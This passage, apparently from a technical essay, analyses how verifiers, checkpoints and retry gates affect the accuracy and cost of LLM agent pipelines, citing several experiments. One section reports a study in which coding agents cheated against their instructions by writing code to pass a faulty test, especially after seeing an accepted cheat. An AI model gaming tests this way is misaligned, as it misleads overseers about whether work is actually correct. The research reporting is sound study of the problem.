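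The rule depends on each check using the same amount of compute, however many steps it covers. This is a good description of a program that compares a final number, but not of a language model that reads every step. If the compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, checking less often saves no verifier compute, so it is best to check after every step. If the compute has a fixed part and a proportional part, the square-root rule still holds, but with a smaller effective value for the compute per check.

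It also assumes that a segment has the same chance of success each time. If one step is much harder than the rest, the system may repeatedly roll back to the same checkpoint. Long segments are then especially wasteful, because each failure at the hard step discards the easy steps before it.

Combining an imperfect check with a perfect one can take less work than using either alone. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives an example with 1,020 steps and a 5 percent error rate. The imperfect check takes the equivalent of 0.2 solver calls, accepts 1 percent of wrong steps and rejects 5 percent of correct ones. The perfect check takes the equivalent of 2. With only the perfect check, the best plan runs it about every five steps and takes 1.81 solver calls per step. Running two imperfect checks on every step takes 1.63 and still leaves a small chance of failure. The best plan overall runs one imperfect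 check on each step and the perfect check after every 51 steps, which takes 1.41 solver calls per step and leaves no errors.

### Tests with GPT-6 Astra

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* tested these ideas in two experiments with GPT-6 Astra. The first used chains of 16 MATH-500 problems, where each problem depends on an earlier answer. The model got every answer right in all 70 chains when it solved one problem at a time, with only the information it needed for that problem and a verifier after each answer. It got every answer right in 64 chains when it had to solve each chain in a single call.

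The six-chain difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the verifier's contribution, because the two methods also divide the work differently. A third method handled one problem at a time but repeated the whole history in every prompt. It got 65 chains fully right and used about 35,000 input tokens per chain, compared with 3,200 for the verified method and 1,300 for the single call.

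The other experiment tested the checkpoint rule. Each chain had 16 steps, and in each step the model had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. It erred on 4.9 percent of steps, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers fixed a rule for choosing the policy that would use the fewest solver calls while failing at most 10 percent of the time. Applying the rule led them to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and used 25.2 solver calls per chain, exactly as forecast, and no other policy that met the target used fewer.

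A related test set the compute for each check at the equivalent of 1, 4 and 16 solver calls. Among the checking intervals tried, those that used the least total compute were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. Each fourfold increase in compute per check therefore doubled the best interval, as the square-root rule predicts.

However, the verifier in these checkpoint tests was a program. It combined the constants for a whole segment and calculated the correct result, and the trial did not count the computation this took. The results are good evidence that the rule picks the right interval when checks are reliable. A language model asked to check four steps at once would make mistakes of its own, which would change both the failure rate and the best interval.

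### Reusing results that passed a check

Rolling back to a checkpoint saves money because the system keeps its earlier work. Suppose a task has two independent parts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the system gets four attempts. It succeeds 68 percent of the time if it must solve both parts in the same attempt, and 88 percent of the time if it can keep a correct answer to one part while it retries the other.

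The second figure assumes that the system knows which answers to keep. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse what happens when it can be wrong. Their system keeps the first result that passes at each step and gives up on the task if R attempts all fail the check. Let ρ be the highest chance that the gate rejects an attempt, and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of completing N steps with every result correct is at least:

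- [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

More retries reduce ρᴿ, the chance of running out of attempts, but leave α unchanged. To guarantee a 90 percent chance of success, α must be below about 1 percent for ten steps and 0.1 percent for a hundred. In the earlier ten-step example with no false rejections, 2.6 percent of accepted steps are wrong, so even with unlimited fresh attempts the system would get all ten steps right only 77 percent of the time.

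If the gate is accurate enough, the number of retries stays manageable. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical task of 100 steps, with up to 12 attempts at each. The gate rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02 percent of accepted results are wrong. The system succeeds more than 95 percent of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, although it must allow for up to 1,200.

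A stricter gate reduces α, but its checks may take more work and it may reject more attempts. The total work therefore depends on the work per attempt, including its check, divided by the chance that the attempt passes. When the solver rarely fails, checks can add more work than they save. In the 1 percent column of the checkpoint table, for example, the plan with one check at the end takes the least work.

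A stored derivation can carry a mistake into later steps even when its final answer is right, because checking the answer does not check the reasoning behind it. Liu and colleagues gave four models pairs of mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2 percent of the time when they saw nothing from the first, 57.2 percent when they saw its answer, and 58.3 percent when they saw its answer and reasoning. But the problems in each pair were unrelated and the prompts had different instructions, so the 21-point gain probably comes from the instructions and is weak evidence about reuse.

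### Cost per successful run

The average cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by the pass rate. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure for a system that designs specialised chips. The system finds the slow functions in scientific software and rewrites them so that a commercial tool can turn them into circuits. Each specialist agent works with a verifier, which sends the work back until it meets the requirements.

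The researchers tested the rewriting stage on one function from a molecular simulation program, using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They started with a single agent and added one part of the design at a time. A run passed if the new code compiled, produced the correct outputs and could be turned into a circuit.

| Design | Runs | Pass rate | Average cost | Average time | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
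| One agent | 75 | 32% | $2.65 | 12 min | $8.28 |
| Six specialists | 73 | 58% | $3.66 | 20 min | $6.37 |
| Specialists with code-rewriting tools | 60 | 75% | $4.07 | 23 min | $5.43 |
| Specialists, tools and verifiers | 30 | 97% | $7.33 | 37 min | $7.58 |

The $8.28 for one agent follows from its average cost and pass rate, although the paper prints $9.17.

Adding verifiers raised the cost per success by 40 percent but cut failures from one run in four to about one in thirty. Nallathambi and colleagues argue that this justifies the extra cost, because a person has to step in when a run fails. On these figures, verifiers save money if dealing with a failed run costs more than about $15, which an engineer's time would easily exceed.

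But the researchers did not compare the verifiers with running the cheaper design again. Three automatic tests determine whether a run passed, so a system could use them to decide whether to accept a result or retry. If failures are independent, up to three runs of the design without verifiers would succeed 98 percent of the time at an average cost of $5.34. The average time would be about 31 minutes, shorter than with verifiers, but a user who needed all three runs would wait 70 minutes. If some failures repeat, the success rate would be lower. Rerunning also requires a trustworthy test of the finished work, which A3D has because it records the original function's inputs and outputs.

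The verifiers at three of the six steps also did nothing useful on this function, accepting the specialist's first result in all 30 runs. Most rejections came in the two steps that rewrite memory access and number types, where 23 percent of first results failed. Removing those three verifiers would have saved money here, but the researchers found one of them crucial on a function with more complicated data.

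## What changes when parts of a pipeline are removed

A3D measured the effect of its verifiers by adding them last and comparing the counts before and after. Many papers instead compare a complete pipeline with a single call to the same model. That comparison can't isolate the verifier's contribution, because the pipeline also has a planner, tools, longer prompts and more computation, any of which could account for the gain.

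A fair test removes one part at a time and keeps the model, tools, problems and budget the same. The budget is the hardest to hold constant. In the standard example, removing the gate and its retry frees the equivalent of 1.15 solver calls per problem, so the comparison system should use them for something else, such as more attempts and a vote.

Another control keeps the retry but rejects answers at random. If the random gate did as well as the real one, the retry alone would explain the gain. With p = 0.70, r = 0.30 and d = 0.15, the real gate rejects 28 percent of answers and raises accuracy from 70 to 75.3 percent. A random gate rejecting the same share would lower accuracy to 69.6 percent, so the 5.7-point difference comes from the verifier's judgment.

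If a planner and a gate prevent the same errors, removing either one changes little, but removing both would do harm. It is therefore worth testing the gate both with and without the planner.

If a system stores both attempts, the developer can measure the gate's effect with less compute by counting the wrong first answers that the retry fixed and subtracting the right ones that it broke. This compares answers within one run, so differences between runs don't affect it. But it assumes that the gate doesn't influence the first answer, which isn't always true.

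### VReAct's five configurations

*VReAct* comes close to a fair test because its five configurations use the same tools and the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions that require four linked facts. Its code checks test, for example, whether an answer exists and has the right type. Its judges are model calls that assess the plan and the answer.

| Planner | Code checks and loop controls | Model judges | Correct |
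|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 of 10 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 of 10 |
| No | Yes | No | 8 of 10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 of 10 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 7 |

The two unchecked systems never gave an answer. They kept searching until they reached a 12-step limit, and when the researchers removed the limit, the systems continued until the model provider cut them off. The checked systems stopped, but they also had loop controls, one of which refuses to repeat an identical search. That control alone might have prevented the endless searching, and no configuration had the controls without the checks.

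Adding a planner to the checked system reduced its score from eight to one. Four subtasks had to share 12 steps, so each had three, just enough to search, read and answer. Mistakes also spread from one subtask to the next. In one run, the second subtask returned the wrong navigator, and the third used that answer. Both answers passed every check because each had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph.

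The judges seem to repair some of this damage, but they did it by discarding the plans. The plan judge rejected all five plans it saw, objecting that they didn't guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. The system then answered without a plan and got four of the five questions right. In the other two runs, the researchers switched off the plan judge, and the system followed its plan and failed both times.

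The test had only five questions. According to the paper, the second pass with the code checks reproduced the first exactly, so "8 of 10" means four of five questions. The planned version's two passes can't have matched exactly, because it succeeded in only one of ten runs. The gap between none and four of five is still large, but it comes from one small model on one kind of task.

### Checking a plan before acting on it

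*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested plan checking on many more tasks and with stronger models. It compared an agent that acts step by step, one that also writes a plan but needn't follow it, one whose plan directs its actions, and one whose plan must first pass a verifier. If the verifier rejects a plan, the planner revises it, up to five candidates.

The study measured both final success and whether every tool call along the way was executable, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments are valid, and the information and conditions the call needs are in place. A program, not a model, judged whether calls were executable. The table gives the percentages for GPT-5.4 on BFCL (a test of function calls), ToolSandbox (where the tools change stored data), and airline and retail customer service.

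| Design | BFCL: success | BFCL: all calls executable | ToolSandbox: success | ToolSandbox: all calls executable | Customer service: success | Customer service: all calls executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61 | 69 | 59 | 74 | 43 | 95 |
| Optional plan | 78 | 78 | 61 | 82 | 46 | 94 |
| Plan directs the agent | 94 | 47 | 69 | 48 | 51 | 93 |
| Checked plan directs the agent | 94 | 94 | 63 | 94 | 46 | 93 |

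On BFCL, the success rate is 33 points higher for the whole pipeline (last row) than for the first row. The check did not contribute to this gain, since the last two rows differ only in the check and the computation it uses, and they have the same success rate. The check did double the share of BFCL runs without an invalid call. On customer service it improved neither measure, possibly because the customer's replies made plans out of date.

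Agents with unchecked plans often made an invalid call, got an error message and recovered. With Llama-4 Maverick on BFCL, 148 of 200 runs succeeded, and 138 of those included an invalid call. An invalid call may add only one step. For example, an agent might try to delete a contact by phone number, get an error, look up the contact's identifier and then delete it correctly. Avoiding such errors matters more when each call costs money or a failed call needs a person's attention.

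A second experiment varied only the verifier. On the same 164 customer-service tasks, every condition started from the same plan and used GPT-5.4 as both planner and executor (the agent that carries out the plan). The baseline had no verifier. Another condition also had none, but its executor was told that the plan had been accepted. The table gives each condition's difference from the baseline.

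| Condition | Change in success, points | 95% interval | Change in tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, but "accepted" message | −7.3 | −14.0 to −1.2 | −8,400 |
| GPT-5.4 verifier, one candidate plan | −1.2 | −7.9 to +5.5 | +700 |
| GPT-4.1 verifier, up to five plans | −8.5 | −16.5 to −0.6 | +7,100 |
| GPT-5.4 verifier, up to five plans | 0.0 | −7.3 to +7.3 | +40,700 |

With the false message, the pipeline solved 12 fewer of the 164 tasks. The executor may have followed flawed plans more closely after being told they were sound, which would also explain the lower token use, but the study did not test this. The evidence is fairly weak because each condition ran only once per task and two of the four intervals only just exclude zero.

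The measured benefit of the strongest verifier depends on the baseline. It did not improve success over using no verifier, and it added about three minutes per task. Its success rate was 7.3 points higher than with the false message that the plan had passed, so real checking may have made up for harm that the message did. A developer deciding whether to install the verifier needs the comparison with no verifier. Because the message may do harm, an easy change to try is running the check without telling the executor that the plan passed.

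Checking each action may help more than checking the plan. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) added parts to a system one at a time and tested it on 50 airline tasks. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a policy rule.

| Design | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 32% |
| With formal verification of the plan | 46% | 32% |
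| With reusable sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| With a monitor that blocks forbidden actions | 60% | 62% |

The large final step is partly due to how success is defined. The monitor enforces the same formal rules that define a violation, so violations fell to zero. With violations ignored, the monitor raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 54 to 60 percent and left Gemini's at 62 percent.

### Where Leni's 11 points came from

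*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measures the effect of the checking loop separately from that of the rest of a commercial product, using tests run by the product's maker, Leni. On 400 tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.25 percent and the full system scored 91.25 percent. Of the 11.0-point gain, 9.5 points came from prompts and other scaffolding (the software around the model) and 1.5 came from the checking loop.

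The loop has good evidence to work with. Opus edits the workbook, and the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates every formula. A small model with special training then compares the resulting values with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Opus makes a correction. The loop ran on 397 tasks:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct workbooks | 357 | 0 | 357 |
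| Wrong workbooks | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The verifier caught 8 of 40 errors (a catch rate of 0.20) and accepted the other 32 (a false-accept rate of 0.80). Opus fixed six of the eight, a fix rate of 0.75, and these six fixes account for the entire 1.5-point difference. Acceptance was also very weak evidence that a workbook was correct, since 92 percent of accepted workbooks were correct, compared with 90 percent of all workbooks before the check.

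By these counts, improving the verifier could help more than improving the repairs. If the verifier caught every error and the fix rate stayed the same, the loop would rescue 30 tasks instead of six. Perfect repairs with the existing verifier would rescue only eight. In Hegde's experiment, by contrast, even a perfect verifier would have helped only modestly because the repairs were weak.

When Opus checked its own workbooks in place of the small model, rescues fell from six to two. This fits the evidence on shared blind spots, but the small model had also been trained to check workbooks, which could explain the difference. Testing a second large model that had neither written the workbooks nor received that training would separate the two explanations, but the company hasn't done this.

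All these counts are small, and the comparison of verifiers rests on single runs. Two full runs of the system gave different results on 11 tasks, mostly because of server failures during the first. The count of zero false alarms also needs an explanation, because 26 tasks went into a second round of checking after the agent changed its output, yet the verifier flagged only eight. The 9.5 points attributed to scaffolding are uncertain because the score for Opus alone came from a public leaderboard, where it ran with a three-line prompt, and the company did not rerun Opus alone in its own software.

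### The errors that remain

A gate changes both the number and the kinds of errors that reach the user. Suppose half of the 300 wrong answers in the standard example are obvious and half are plausible, and the gate accepts 5 percent of the obvious ones and 55 percent of the plausible ones. The overall false-accept rate is still 30 percent, but about 82 of the 90 accepted wrong answers are plausible, which raises their share from 50 to 92 percent. Someone who skims the accepted answers will find few mistakes, even though one in eight of those answers is wrong.

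Obvious errors can account for a large share of an unchecked system's failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, the multi-agent system AgentVerse running on a 14-billion-parameter model. Format errors caused 22 percent of its failures on graduate-level science questions and 57 percent on mathematics. A format rule would catch these errors easily.

*VReAct* describes the same change in exploratory runs with larger models. These models no longer searched endlessly and gave fluent answers. On harder questions, some answers depended on the wrong person or place but still passed the code checks. The answer judge rejected some of these because the evidence was about someone else or didn't support the claim. The paper gives no counts for these runs.

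The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from a close reading of 150 records of multi-agent runs, and their full dataset has more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. MAST has three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores part of its instructions.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent withholds information or disregards what another has found.
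- **Task verification:** for example, the system stops too early or approves a wrong result.

A gate is meant to catch failures from MAST's first two groups, but it can cause failures in the third, verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate problems. In these runs, verification failures strongly predicted task failure. Part of this link is true by definition, because approving a wrong final answer counts as both a verification failure and a task failure.

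*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential forecasting pipeline that gave a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Each handoff made the forecast look better supported than it was.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models discuss an answer over multiple rounds. They developed a newer classification of failures from 3,211 failed debates and also examined 500 successful ones, 91 percent of which contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. The clearest difference was that 60 percent of failed debates kept a wrong framing of the problem after a chance to correct it, compared with 8 percent of successful ones.

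Debates have no accept-or-retry gate, so this is only indirect evidence about pipelines, but it suggests that a retry should include a chance to question the first attempt's interpretation of the problem. Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the debates at a time. Neither giving the models explicit roles nor increasing their number from three to seven had a detectable effect. Letting them look up documents cut the failure rate on questions with linked facts from 74.6 to 36.4 percent.

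### Correct answers reported wrongly

A pipeline can lose a correct answer after the gate accepts it, because a model that writes the final reply may misstate the result. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied this problem in systems that use a logic solver, a program that decides whether any set of values can satisfy a formula. One model call turns the question into a formula, and the solver returns a verdict with a certificate that another program can check. The certificate guarantees the verdict, but not the sentence that a second model call writes to report it to the user.

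In the last step, the model must interpret the solver's result as well as copy it. To check whether a property always holds, the solver is given a formula that describes a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" then means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. A model can copy this result correctly and still conclude that the property fails.

In tests of five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the researchers found only four wrong reports in 240 cases under normal conditions, all from Llama 3.1 8B. When they placed misleading text in the model's input, the average rate of wrong conclusions rose to 61 percent. More than half of the replies with wrong conclusions still quoted the verdict correctly.

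Huang and Deng recommend that ordinary code state the conclusion. In an accept-or-retry pipeline, the equivalent is to return the exact answer the verifier judged and let the model add only an explanation. Designs like *The Trace Is the State*, where the verifier writes the final answer itself, can't do this and need a second check that covers the final text. An experiment that scores only the final text will also count mistakes in the wording as verifier errors.

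### How one verdict affects later work

The accuracy formulas assume that a verdict affects only the answer it judges. This assumption can fail, because a later model call may receive the verdict or have advance information about what the gate accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test. Used as a gate, the tests for these problems rejected every correct program and accepted the cheats.

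Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

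Describing the gate in the instructions was enough to make more agents cheat. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Like the false acceptance message in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment, the sentence changed the agents' behaviour before any verifier had judged their work. Removing the verifier but keeping its description in the prompt therefore doesn't remove the gate's whole effect.

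Better verification only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer that read the code approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and also that any visible cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method that passes the test.

The second explanation matters for retries because an accept-or-retry loop often shows the solver its rejected attempt. When agents saw a cheat presented as their own earlier work, 72 of 84 copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. If a check rejects a cheat and sends the code back, the solver may therefore cheat again.

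Starting a new context seems to reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had an empty record. A warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule also reduced cheating, from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

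Every problem in these experiments had a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use. They give a reason to check a test for faults when a solver repeatedly fails it, instead of just asking the solver to try again.

### What to log

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message. A log of crashes and rejections would not include these runs, so developers also need to examine answers that the gate accepted.

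For each problem, the log should contain the plan, the hypothesis, both attempts, and every verdict with its score and objections. It should also record the threshold, the model versions and the text the user saw. With only the final answers, a reader can't tell whether a retry corrected a wrong answer or replaced a correct one with a wrong one.

To measure the gate's errors, someone has to label a sample of first answers as correct or wrong, and the sample must include accepted ones. Suppose a system handles 10,000 problems and the gate accepts 7,200 first answers. The developer labels 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers, chosen at random, and scales up the results:

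| Gate's decision | Wrong in the sample | Estimated correct, all problems | Estimated wrong, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 25 of 200 | 6,300 | 900 |
| Reject | 150 of 200 | 700 | 2,100 |

These totals give a solver accuracy of 70 percent (7,000 of 10,000), a true-accept rate of 90 percent (6,300 of 7,000), and a false-accept rate of 30 percent (900 of 3,000). The rejected sample alone could not have given any of these rates. The estimates are still rough, because uncertainty about the 25 wrong answers alone means the false-accept rate could be from about 23 to 38 percent.

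Labelling the second attempts for the 200 rejected answers gives the repair and damage rates. The damage rate would be based on only 50 correct answers, so a developer who suspects that retries cause harm should label more rejections.

With labels for both attempts, the pattern of results points to the stage to examine first:

| What the log shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Wrong first answer, accepted | The verifier or the threshold |
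| Correct first answer, rejected, then a wrong answer | The verifier, then the instructions for revising |
| The same wrong answer twice | The plan, or a retry that keeps too much of the first attempt |
| Two different wrong answers | The solver, or a problem that is too hard for it |
| One correct answer and one wrong, and the system returns the wrong one | The fallback rule |
| Correct answer accepted, wrong text shown to the user | The step that writes the reply |

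The table gives only a first guess, because a solver can follow a bad plan correctly and still return a wrong answer. To test the guess, the developer can replace one stage's output with a correct one and rerun everything after it. In the cookie problem, this means changing the total from 24 to 96. If the solver then returns 6, the fault was in the total. Several reruns are better than one, since a model may succeed on a single rerun by chance.

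Asking a model to read the log and name the cause is quicker but less reliable. In *MAESTRO*, several judge models disagreed about why runs had failed, even though they received the same final responses and the correct answers. Human annotators also disagreed in Pitre and colleagues' study, where their sets of detailed error labels overlapped by 73 percent on average.

The effort becomes more worthwhile over time, because a fixed pipeline tends to repeat its mistakes. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) found that any one system usually has a limited range of failures that keep recurring, although very few records have a labelled cause. A developer can turn a repeated failure into a code check. In *VReAct*, the judge caught an agent returning a placeholder instead of an answer, and three lines of code could then detect that failure.

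Full records also let researchers correct published results. Leni had reported a score of 77.6 percent on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools. Dastidar regraded all 803 stored runs and found that this figure mixed single attempts with the best of several. Counting one attempt per task gave 75.2 percent, and counting the best of all runs gave 83.0 percent. The choice of which attempts to count changed the score by 7.8 points, while the checking loop had added an estimated one point.
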